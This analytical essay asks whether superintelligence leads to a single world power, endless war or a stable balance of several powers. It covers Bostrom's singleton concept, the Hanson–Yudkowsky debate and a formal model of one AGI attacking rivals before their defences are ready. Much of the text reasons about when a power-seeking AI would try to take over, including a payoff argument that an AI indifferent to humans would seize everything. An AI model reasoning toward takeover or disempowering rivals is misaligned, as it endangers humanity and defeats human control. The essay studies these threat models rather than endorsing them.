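# Singleton, Perpetual War or Stable Multipolarity After the Singularity

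## The claim, its terms and a test for it

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines one day to surpass human beings in every kind of intellectual work. Such a machine, called a superintelligence, could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in the essay *Paths to singleton*, called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Others call it the singularity, and the world after it the post-singularity world. Writers disagree about whether several superintelligent powers, or several states armed with superintelligence, could coexist in that world indefinitely. Some think one power must end up ruling. Others think the only alternative to a single ruler is endless war. Still others think several independent powers could keep a lasting peace.

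The singularity could leave one dominant power or several. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi grants that it might give one country the means to conquer the world, but adds that several countries could go through it together or in quick succession, so that none gets far enough ahead to conquer the others.

### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for the one-ruler outcome. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, this agency can "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and exert "effective control over major features of its domain", such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

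A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough that if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, the cultures and their values would together count as one. A single moral code could also be a singleton if it had enough followers and workable means of monitoring and enforcement, because outsiders would then find it in their own interest to join. A singleton may contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

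Whether something is a singleton also depends on what is within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton while independent space colonies were within its reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if none could ever affect another.

Everyday usage is narrower than Bostrom's. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, the wiki entry *Singleton* gives only two examples: a machine that has gone through an intelligence explosion, and a world government with mind control and surveillance technology. A reader who thinks only of those examples will take "there will be a singleton" as a much bolder forecast than Bostrom made. He thought a singleton, in his broad sense, was more likely than not.

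In a mailing-list message titled *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton, and wrote that the concept had "more to do with global efficiency" than with unity of mind. His example of a world without a singleton was a race to colonise space, modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, that would burn up resources to nobody's benefit. The original contrast was therefore between a singleton and waste, rather than war. The same message allowed that several post-singularity paths might be possible.

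### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims about the long run:

1. A singleton is the eventual outcome, whatever happens on the way (the inevitability view).
2. Only a singleton or unending war can last (the two-outcome view).
3. A stable multipolar state is possible: several independent powers, none under a common authority, can live at peace in a way that survives shocks.

On the two-outcome view, the world will either have a single highest agency or be at war forever. This does not follow from the fact that the world either has a single highest agency or does not, which is indisputable but predicts nothing. The view requires the further premise that every lasting world with several top powers is at war. That premise concerns weapons, incentives and institutions, so logic alone cannot establish it.

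The inevitability view is stronger still, since it also denies that war can last. One sound case of a stable multipolar state would refute both views, but not weaker claims, such as Bostrom's, that a singleton is probable.

Writers who map the possible outcomes seldom treat war as the alternative to a singleton. *Paths to singleton* pairs the singleton with a "stable multipolar outcome". LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines its subject as a world that no single AI or agent takes over, with no mention of fighting. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists three stable outcomes, which are unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. Strictly speaking, existential catastrophe is a counterexample to the two-outcome view, since a world without survivors has neither a ruler nor a war. But a defender of that view can easily exclude it by restricting the claim to worlds in which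 somebody survives.

Assadi's paper gives a better reason to doubt the missing premise. He worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A world government could prevent this, but so could strong coordination among independent states or a defensive advantage so great that each group can ignore its competitors, neither of which requires a ruler. If all three fail, Assadi's scenarios lead to relentless competition, which may be dreadful but need not be war. In one example, digital minds evolve to be ever better at their jobs and lose whatever does not help them work.

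### How a definition can settle the question

On 30 November 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay "Singletons Rule OK". *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK* summarises it as arguing that a well-made singleton may be preferable to many agents who can protect themselves only by constant defence and deterrence. One reader took this to mean that after the singularity there would be either one dominant group or a high likelihood of total war, which is close to the two-outcome view.

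Other readers discussed how to stop a sadist who owns a solar system and fills it with people to torture, if nobody rules over him. One commenter suggested that a hundred neighbours could threaten him with star-powered lasers. Another objected that Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a broadly shared moral code with provisions for its propagation and defence. The first replied that if the word is that broad, we already live in a singleton, and no one will mind keeping that feature of today's world.

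The reply is a good one. If every enforced peace counts as a singleton, a defender of the two-outcome view can reclassify any group of powers that keep the peace by watching and restraining each other as one power. No observation could then refute the view, so we could learn nothing about the future from it.

The objection overstates how far Bostrom's text supports this move. He required the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A hundred neighbours who agree only on one prohibition fall far short of that requirement.

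Matolcsi (2026) makes the same slide in *Pause at least after unipolarity*. He expects the world to arrive at stable "unipolarity", and one way he says it could get there is for nations to grow so friendly that a great-power war becomes as unimaginable as one between France and Germany today. But France and Germany have separate governments and armies. A world of great powers on such terms would be multipolar in the ordinary sense, and if it lasted, it would be the stable multipolarity that the two-outcome view rules out.

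The opposite mistake is to count every armed peace as a war. Matolcsi describes a world that never reaches unipolarity as a "never-ending cold war", in which missiles stay pointed for ever and the balance never breaks. He thinks this is unlikely but possible. Such a peace would be expensive and frightening, but it would not be a war. If enforced peace counts as "singleton" and armed peace counts as "war", very few outcomes remain that could test the claim.

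### War, armed peace and competition

Two powers that bomb each other's data centres are at war. The United States and the Soviet Union lived in an armed peace, with thousands of missiles aimed at each other and none fired. France and Germany are in peaceful competition, since they compete for car buyers without preparing to fight each other. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, treats arming without open conflict as a normal case, since weapons can deter attacks and help in bargaining. Bostrom pointed out that arms races are costly even when they don't lead to war. That cost is a reason to dislike armed peace, but whether armed peace can last is a separate question.

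To reason about who would win a fight, economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting resources into its chance of victory. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that one may also read the result as each side's share of the prize. There are two common forms, and Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived both from axioms. In the first, the ratio of the two efforts determines the odds. If one side commits resources x and the other y, the first side wins with probability

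p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where the exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. A power with twice its rival's resources wins two times in three when m is 1, and eight times in nine when m is 3. In the second form the difference between the efforts determines the odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k measures how strongly each unit of lead affects a side's chance of winning. A side with 100 units against 90 has the same chance as a side with 20 against 10, whereas under the ratio form the side with 20 has the better chance.

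Neither formula, as it stands, distinguishes the attacker from the defender. To do that, we need the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. We can represent it simply by discounting the attacker's resources. If a unit spent on attack is worth only a third of a unit spent on defence, and m is 1, an attacker with the same resources as its victim wins one time in four. Assadi's example is North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. He also gives an example in which the balance favours the attacker. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

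### The test

A proposed counterexample to the two-outcome view has to meet six conditions.

1. At least two powers can survive an attack. After the worst that a rival can do, each must keep enough to strike back or to rebuild. It also helps if the rival knows this, and here Assadi sees a difficulty: the United States might find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear strike without revealing something that makes retaliation easier to prevent.

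2. No common authority commands them. The line is not sharp. Assadi, who starts from Max Weber's definition of the state as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate violence, cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. A workable question is whether a member can leave and still defend itself. Powers that sign a treaty and keep their own forces pass. Matolcsi describes AI systems that would enforce a treaty with so much military strength that no government could pull out, and that arrangement fails, however freely the governments entered it. Some pictures of peaceful trade fail as well. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many, much recent economic writing imagines AI agents trading under existing governments, law and property rights. If those governments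 can still compel the agents, their peace tells us little about powers with nobody above them.

3. No power gains by striking first. Suppose that two equal powers each hold 50 units of wealth, and that a war would destroy 20 of the 100 and give the winner the rest. A power that cares only about its expected wealth attacks if its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 per cent. At even odds it stays at home, since it expects 40 from war and has 50 already. Let surprise double the effective strength of whoever moves first, and with m at 1 its chance rises to two in three, its expected takings to 53, and the peace is gone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has a general version, in which peace among several advanced AIs probably requires that every one of them expects to lose by seizing power. This is a conjecture. The paper's formal results cover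 one AI and one human.

4. The peace survives growth, new entrants and mistakes. A balance that holds between today's powers may fail when one of them grows faster, and Assadi recalls that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15. New AIs may appear, and old ones may copy themselves. Leaders also miscalculate: the First World War might not have happened, he suggests, had those who began it understood that it would be total. Bertrand Russell's failed forecast is instructive here. Around 1950 he predicted global war, world government or a collapse of population by 2000, and none of them came. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, one explanation is that military technology stopped leaping ahead and nobody built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. Another gives some of the credit to the treaty that capped such defences. If the first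 is right, the Cold War peace has not yet faced the kind of growth that a superintelligence would bring.

5. It lasts over the period in question. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* speaks of a "stable-ish equilibrium or at least a long period", and these are very different things. A peace with a constant 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year has better than one chance in three of lasting a century, but only about one in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. To last indefinitely, it needs a risk that falls towards zero, and falls fast enough. Singletons deserve the same scrutiny. A world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would, as Assadi remarks, have covered a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left.

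6. The result is not simply assumed. *Paths to singleton* takes as a working assumption that multipolar worlds can turn into singletons while singletons are always stable, on the ground that an established singleton would have both the motive and the means to suppress rivals. Grant that, and any steady yearly chance of the change, however small, produces a singleton in the end. The essay also treats agents with the same goals as a single agent, so that some multipolar worlds drop out before the analysis starts. A model in which all parties keep every treaty begs the question in the other direction.

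## The argument that a singleton is inevitable

The claim that every path ends in a singleton requires that something eventually unite the world and that nothing ever divide it again. Bostrom gave reasons for expecting the first but offered only a conjecture about the second.

### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom began with the historical trend toward larger political units, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. Assadi traces it back into biology, from single cells to many-celled bodies to ant colonies, but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. We'd expect the number of top-level units to fall if they were eventually going to merge into one, but also if the mergers were going to stop at five or two.

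Bostrom's second reason is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI would help a single authority keep control of the world. A large enough lead in AI, or in machines that build things atom by atom, might let one group stop everyone else from catching up. He concedes that cryptography makes a singleton harder to maintain, at least one that relies on strong central control.

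His remaining reason is that demand for a singleton may grow, because some problems may have no solution while many independent agencies sit at the top. He lists arms races, a scramble for space, the abuse of a technological monopoly, and evolutionary pressure towards a world that nobody wants. As these problems become more obvious, support for a common authority could grow. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the need for an institution does not guarantee that anyone will build it. Assadi points out that global bodies still mostly lack the power to coerce states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building bombs. Still, he warns against looking only at existing institutions. An observer in the year 600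 who asked whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have studied Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

Bostrom judged the "singleton hypothesis" to be "more likely true than not", which is well short of inevitable. The hypothesis is only that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, so it would be true even if that singleton later fell apart. He was tentative about permanence, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if security technology allowed it to prevent internal challenges.

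### The race for the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives a formal model of the scramble for space. In it, "seeds" fly to "oases" around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds at stars farther out. Over a long enough journey, only the lineages with the highest sustainable average speed stay near the front. Suppose that one lineage averages 10 per cent of the speed of light and another 9.9 per cent. After 100,000 years the first is 10,000 light-years out and the second 9,900, and if they travel in the same direction, the slower one finds every star already taken. The colonists at the front need not have wanted such a life, because the settlers who stopped to enjoy a star fell behind. Hanson used this selection effect to predict which oases colonists would settle, how long they would stay, how many seeds they would launch and how fast the seeds would fly.

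The prediction assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in oases that colonists have not yet reached, a condition Hanson stated when he announced the paper. Bostrom describes the model as a forecast of what would happen without a singleton, but the condition does not support so strong a reading. Independent powers that respected and defended one another's claims could also enforce property rights, if they were able to police the frontier. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote more generally that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He noted that coordination in nature is only local, occurring among genes within a body and creatures within a tribe. If coordination does fail, the model predicts a wasteful race, possibly without any fighting.

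### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008

Yudkowsky relied on this model in "Singletons Rule OK", his reply to "Total Tech Wars", which Hanson had published a day earlier. In these essays and their comments, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) disagreed about whether one project could gain the power to take over the world, and about what effect talking about such a takeover would have.

Hanson's example was brain emulation, in which computers run copies of human minds. A group that made the last breakthrough alone might gain enormous wealth. If it also believed itself to be in a total war, it might refuse to trade and use its whole lead to build weapons. Hanson thought that a total war exists exactly when some substantial group believes that it does. Such a war need not involve any shooting for a long time, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and arm at the end. But people can see any big technology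 in terms of total war, so anyone who thinks AI is special needs to explain why. Hanson observed that most conflicts in our society take place within systems of peace and property, and that the winners seldom do the losers much harm.

Yudkowsky replied that the technology may settle the matter whatever people believe. He distinguished three cases:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if all the participants keep their discoveries secret.
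- Progress is steeper, so that a secretive leader would pull away through compound growth, but sharing technology would prevent this. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged here, and that only here could a belief in total war bring one about.
- Progress contains cliffs. Even after everyone has shared everything, one further discovery gives its owner the option of taking over the world. He placed AI here.

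How large a lead an AI could gain is an empirical question. Yudkowsky assumed a large one and asked what an AI with no concern for human beings would do with it, given a choice between 10 units of value from trade and 1,000 from taking the universe. With these payoffs, he assumed that the others have almost nothing to sell and cannot hit back. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, it should attack whenever its chance of success exceeds 1 per cent. If trade were worth 500, it would need better than even odds. So the argument works for an AI that already has a decisive lead, but is little help in predicting how rivals of similar strength would act.

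Yudkowsky argued mainly that a world of many powers would be dreadful. Agents who can all attack one another must use huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they also race to burn the cosmic commons, and most of them degenerate into creatures that do little but seize resources and reproduce. This is a reason to want a singleton, but it doesn't show that one is inevitable. Yudkowsky didn't insist on a singleton either. He wrote that a satisfactory future needs "if not a singleton, the existence of certain stable global properties", strong enough to prevent the race and the worst cruelties. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would try to have uploaded human minds set up a constitutional system under majority control. James Miller, the reader who took Yudkowsky to predict either one dominant group or probable total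 war, thought Yudkowsky and Hanson might not disagree, because Hanson was discussing the period after brain emulation and Yudkowsky the period after an intelligence explosion, and a long time might separate the two.

Hanson granted that we might choose a singleton if we could pick the kind we wanted, but he worried about the fight to create one. Telling the world that you are building an AI and expect it to take over sounded to him like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". Yudkowsky rejected the label. Hanson had described a side in a total war as treating every dealing with the enemy as zero-sum and never cooperating. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world each time he shopped at a supermarket, and that there had been no violence yet.

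Yudkowsky was right about the word, but Hanson's worry does not depend on it. Hanson compared the situation to a person who shows that he intends to squash an ant but has badly underestimated what the ant can do in response. If new AIs cannot easily take over, a project that announces a plan to do so frightens everyone else into acting against it, and causes serious conflict without producing a ruler. The belief that a singleton is inevitable could therefore cause a war that would not otherwise have happened.

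A blunter argument, made in an online forum debate in 2012, is that an AI that lets rivals arise will have to fight constantly for its life and its goals, and will eventually lose. It should therefore become a singleton at the first opportunity. The argument has some force, because an AI with a 99 per cent chance of winning each fight has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them. But this shows at most that each particular power will fall. If new powers replace the fallen ones, as new firms replace bankrupt ones, the world can have many powers forever. The premise that rivals must fight is also doubtful. The argument's proponent conceded in the debate that an AI's behaviour depends on its values and its estimate of the others' strength, and that he was reasoning with all else equal.

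### The argument as a calculation

The best version of the inevitability argument does without constant fighting. It needs only a small, persistent chance of unification, by whatever means. The chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet, is a hazard rate. If h(t) is the hazard rate of unification at time t, and a singleton never breaks up, the probability that the world still has several powers at time T is

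S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Whether a singleton is inevitable depends on the integral, which is the hazard added up over time. If the integral grows without limit, S falls to zero and a singleton is eventually certain. If it approaches a finite number, plurality has some chance of lasting forever. The table shows four cases. The starting rate of 0.1 per cent a year is illustrative and not based on evidence.

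| Yearly chance of unification | Yearly chance of break-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for ever | None | A singleton exists after 1,000 years with probability 63%, and after 10,000 years with probability 99.995% |
| 0.1% for ever | 0.1% for ever | A singleton exists after 1,000 years with probability 43%, and about half the time in the long run |
| 0.1% at first, halving every century | None | Plurality survives for ever with probability 87% |
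| 0.1% at first, half that after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, and so on | None | Plurality survives 1,000 years with probability 50%, but not for ever |

The inevitability view assumes that a singleton is an absorbing state, which the world can enter but never leave. It also assumes that the world never becomes harder to unite, however long its powers have had to build up their defences. Given both assumptions, a singleton eventually forms, and the yearly chance of one forming affects only how long that takes.

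In the second case, singletons can break up. If a is the yearly chance of unification and b the yearly chance of break-up, a singleton exists for a share a/(a + b) of the long run. That share is one half if the two chances are equal and 91 per cent if break-up is ten times rarer than unification, so there can be a singleton for most of the future even though none is permanent. This case also separates Bostrom's hypothesis from the inevitability view, because a singleton is certain to form at some point, as he expected, but is also certain to break up later.

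The third case still assumes that a singleton would last forever, but the opportunity to create one fades, as it might if defences improved or technology stopped producing surprises. If the hazard declines smoothly, it adds up to 0.144 over all time, and plurality has about an 87 per cent chance, exp(−0.144), of lasting forever. If the hazard instead drops in a single step at the end of each century, the total is 0.2 and the chance is 82 per cent. In the fourth case the yearly hazard also falls towards zero, but too slowly for plurality to last. The probability that it survives T years is 1,000/(1,000 + T), which shrinks towards zero.

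The hazard, meaning the yearly chance of unification, need not change smoothly, and Yudkowsky's cliff is a spike in it. If the chance were 10 per cent a year during ten years of very rapid progress in AI, the probability of a singleton emerging in that decade would be 65 per cent. If several powers remained at the end of it, the chance of a later singleton would depend on the hazard after that. These figures do not measure whether the powers are at war in the meantime, so even the first case does not support the claim that war is the only alternative to a singleton.

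### Could a singleton break up?

A singleton's size is one reason to expect that it would not last forever. Orders travel no faster than light, so a ruler of many star systems needs deputies who can act alone. This creates a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to pursue your aims instead of their own. Tight rules keep deputies loyal but make them worse at their work, just as army units do worse when officers in the field cannot decide for themselves. Looser rules make deputies more useful but may give them enough freedom to rebel.

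Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues more broadly that no mind or political order can stay unified. The essay claims that a successful set of values changes the world until the values no longer fit it, as American liberty has become ambiguous through its own success. A large agent must also divide its work among parts, which develop their own interests. Armies, intelligence agencies and industries come into conflict even when they agree on ultimate aims, and an AI's data centres might too. Finally, a ruler of everything has no enemy left, so factions that once cooperated against an outside threat start seeking power over each other and sometimes fight.

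The loss of the common enemy is the most interesting of these points, because it undermines the extrapolation from history. If rivalry holds large units together, the last merger removes the force that made the earlier ones last. But Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that having no rivals would help a world dictatorship last. Its subjects would have no outside world to show them that a better life is possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought "avoid all change" was an easier rule to follow correctly than "avoid all change that weakens the regime". Both effects seem real, and we cannot learn from past empires which is stronger, since they all had neighbours.

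Palladium also sees signs in mathematics that stable unity is impossible. It cites proofs by Kurt Gödel and others that formal systems cannot establish certain facts about themselves, and the failure of a long research programme to design a provably stable agent. This is the weakest part of the case, because a system's inability to prove certain facts about itself doesn't limit how long it can last, and a singleton needs only a low enough chance of failure. Bostrom's singleton may also be full of agents who disagree, as long as some highest agency can settle their disputes. The essay's arguments therefore count far more against a single mind that imposes one fixed set of values than against a loose world federation.

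Defenders of the durable singleton reply that digital rulers would avoid the main causes of human instability. Assadi, citing a 2022 paper on AI and "lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives several reasons why an advanced AI might preserve complicated values indefinitely. It need not age or die, so no successor would bring different opinions. Its owners can copy it, error correction can repair damaged data, and someone can restore an earlier version if its goals drift.

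Error correction can make random data corruption extremely rare. If a system stores three copies of a piece of data and goes by the majority, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Random decay is therefore a poor reason to expect a singleton to fail. But if all three copies contain the same design flaw, they fail together, and majority voting can't correct the error. Perfect copying also doesn't determine what a deputy will do once it has learned something its maker did not foresee. A ruler could keep its deputies loyal by forbidding them to learn or by wiping their memories at regular intervals, but they would then handle surprises badly.

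Clumsiness might be fatal to an AI competing with others, but a singleton with no rivals within reach could tolerate a great deal of it, and might accept it to avoid losing everything. The case for a very durable singleton is therefore stronger than Palladium allows, though nobody has shown that the risk of break-up falls to zero. The same techniques also support the case against a singleton, because if an AI can keep its goals intact for a million years, several independent powers that want to live in peace can, in principle, keep that goal intact too.

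### Competition that nobody chose

Assadi's "evolutionary future" shows that powers may not be free to choose how they live even when nobody rules them and they are not at war. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew, and over thousands of years they displaced or converted nearly everyone else, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Nobody decided on the change, and with Stone Age technology nobody could have stopped it. Farmers and hunter-gatherers did fight over land, but farmers prevailed because farming supported more people. Economic competition can reward an unwanted way of life without any fighting.

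According to Assadi, competition could decide the future in two ways. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the competitors want, in which case a world government that formed late would carry out preferences produced by the earlier struggle. The timing of a singleton therefore matters, and the inevitability argument does not cover it.

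Assadi's three ways out are a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage, and the last two have precedents. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States have coordinated in a similar way on a larger scale, against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Andaman islanders had a defensive advantage, and were safe for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them. Groups with ideals that put them at a competitive disadvantage might also compete hard for a while and live by those ideals once they were safe, an idea that Assadi traces to Shulman, but they might lack the patience to do so.

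Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He recommends no particular numbers. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of failing gets 12.5 per cent, and someone who gives each a one-in-five chance gets 0.8 per cent. The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three are missing, and that humanity does not die out or lose control to its own machines first. The result is only a lower bound because a safeguard might exist but not be used. A world government, for example, might permit competition it had the power to stop.

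## Can the first superintelligence defeat the rest?

A lead in AI could produce a singleton in two ways. The first superintelligence might disable every rival before any could protect itself, which depends mainly on how long an attack takes. Or it might grow so much faster than the others that they no longer mattered, which depends mainly on whether growth speeds up as a power gets bigger.

### Attack before defence

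The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine the first way in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future. They write about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), by which they mean machines that plan strategically and seek power. The first AGI has a reason to disable the second, which might one day get in its way, and the second has a reason to prepare for this. Their Lag-Attack-Defence model describes the contest with four lengths of time:

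- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

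An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the first AGI's takeoff, the earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT. The second AGI starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AGI therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

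AT < LT + DT

Suppose that takeoff lasts 100 days, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The attack comes on day 130, and the defence is ready on day 118. If takeoff lasts only 10 days, the attack comes on day 40 and the defence is ready on day 28. In both cases the defender has 12 days to spare.

The rule favours the attacker. A defender who works exactly as fast as the attacker still loses, because it started later.

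The cancellation is surprising, since much of the debate about superintelligence concerns the speed of takeoff. It holds only if both takeoffs last equally long and the relative strength of the two sides makes no difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an argument by Bostrom against the second condition. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to a machine that drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival reaches the self-improvement stage only in month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the simple model, the gap in capability helps the leader only if it shortens the attack or lengthens the defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if an attack's chance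 of success depended on relative capability, as it does in the contest success functions described earlier.

### Two numerical cases

Nobody knows the four durations, so the model needs probabilities. One method is to rank lag, attack and defence by length. The leader wins whenever the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to last days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. In their example, this person assigns a probability of 92 per cent to the orderings in which the leader must win. In the remaining 8 per cent, the attack takes longest, and the result depends on whether lag and defence together take longer than the attack.

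The other method treats each duration as a normally distributed random variable with a mean and a standard deviation (SD):

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that one power results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, SD 3 | Mean 6, SD 1 | Mean 3, SD 1 | Almost 1 |
| Mean 15, SD 3 | Mean 30, SD 3 | Mean 3, SD 1 | About 0.003 |

We can check the second case using LT + DT − AT, which is positive when the leader wins. Its mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three durations are independent, their variances add, so its standard deviation is √(3² + 1² + 3²) = √19, or about 4.36. Zero is therefore 12/4.36 = 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and if the quantity is normally distributed, the leader has about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning.

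The leader's chance is so low largely because the model assumes narrow spreads. Tripling every standard deviation while keeping the same means raises it from 0.3 per cent to about 18 per cent. Nobody can estimate the length of an attack by one superintelligence on another to within a few days, so the model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that an attack is likely to be quicker than both the lag and the defence. They use an example from computer security. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The attack works 99 times in 100, because the defender has almost certainly fixed a different flaw. But if the defender has found and fixed 95 flaws and the attacker has found 5, the attack works only about 23 per cent of the time. The advantage can therefore move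 from the attacker to the defender as both sides put more resources into finding flaws.

Defenders can also prepare before the contest begins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that engineers use AI to find and repair flaws in advance, which would shorten the defence time. Something like this happened in 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the developer Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and its partners used the model to fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. This gives defenders a head start, but we can't tell from the number of flaws found how many remain.

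Scarce computing power could also help the defender. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If limits on computing power make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, while the lag and defence together take 126. The defender now wins because the lag has stayed the same.

### Would the leader attack?

The simple model has the first AGI attack as soon as it can. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop this assumption, the leader compares what it expects from attacking with what it has already. Let V be the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of leaving the rival alone. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

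pV + (1 − p)F > N, or p > (N − F)/(V − F)

If victory (V) is worth 100, peace (N) 60 and failure (F) 40, the leader attacks if it thinks its chance of winning exceeds one in three. If retaliation or a loss of trade pushes F down to 0, that chance must exceed 60 per cent. If failure is no worse than peace, so that F equals N, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, and peace only somewhat more than failure, which makes an attack nearly always worth trying.

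That ranking is an assumption about what AGIs want. An AGI that cared little for extra resources would set N close to V and would need better odds before it attacked, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example when trade is worth more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose designing AGIs with limited ambitions, among other measures. They think changing an AGI's beliefs or goals may be more feasible than directly altering the attack, defence and lag times.

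For the defender, they find that almost any chance of success makes a defence worthwhile, since the alternative is permanent defeat. This result depends on their assumption that defending takes few resources. The choice would be harder if it took half of the second AGI's resources.

Letting each AGI choose whether to attack or defend changes little. The second AGI can win by attacking only if LT + AT < DT, so it must make up for its late start, and the first AGI may attack while the second prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge a failed attack to be about as good for the first AGI as a successful defence, so it has little reason to choose defence.

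Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. Suppose the lag is six months, an attack takes four months and a defence takes one. An AGI that knows it is first will win if it attacks, because its attack finishes after four months and its rival's defence would not be ready until the seventh. If it thinks it has an even chance of being first, its chance of victory falls to 50 per cent, because an attack from second place would take ten months to finish and the leader's defence would be ready after one. With the payoffs that required a 60 per cent chance of victory, it would now hold back. It also has a new reason to defend itself, since it may be under attack.

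More rivals make it harder for an attacker to rule alone, because it must beat each one before that rival's defence is ready and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 92 per cent chance against each of nine rivals, it would beat them all only 47 per cent of the time. In practice the chances would be linked, because a method that defeats one AGI may defeat others of the same design.

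Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AGIs cannot bargain. They argue that a leader who accepted concessions would still gain by attacking afterwards. This commitment problem also underlies arguments for preventive war. If trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its word, several powers would be more likely to survive.

### Surviving the first attack

In this model, "multipolar" means only that the second AGI finished its defence in time or that the first never attacked. The model has a single round and assumes that a completed defence holds against every later attack, so it does not cover whether the survivors go on to fight, arm against each other or trade.

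Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world of several AGIs because, if only one AGI in ten shares human values, a lone winner has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, while a large population will include some friendly members for people to ally with. But they warn that the survivors could go to war and that humanity could die as a bystander in "long-term ineffectual warfare". Such a world would count as multipolar in their model and would also fit the two-outcome view.

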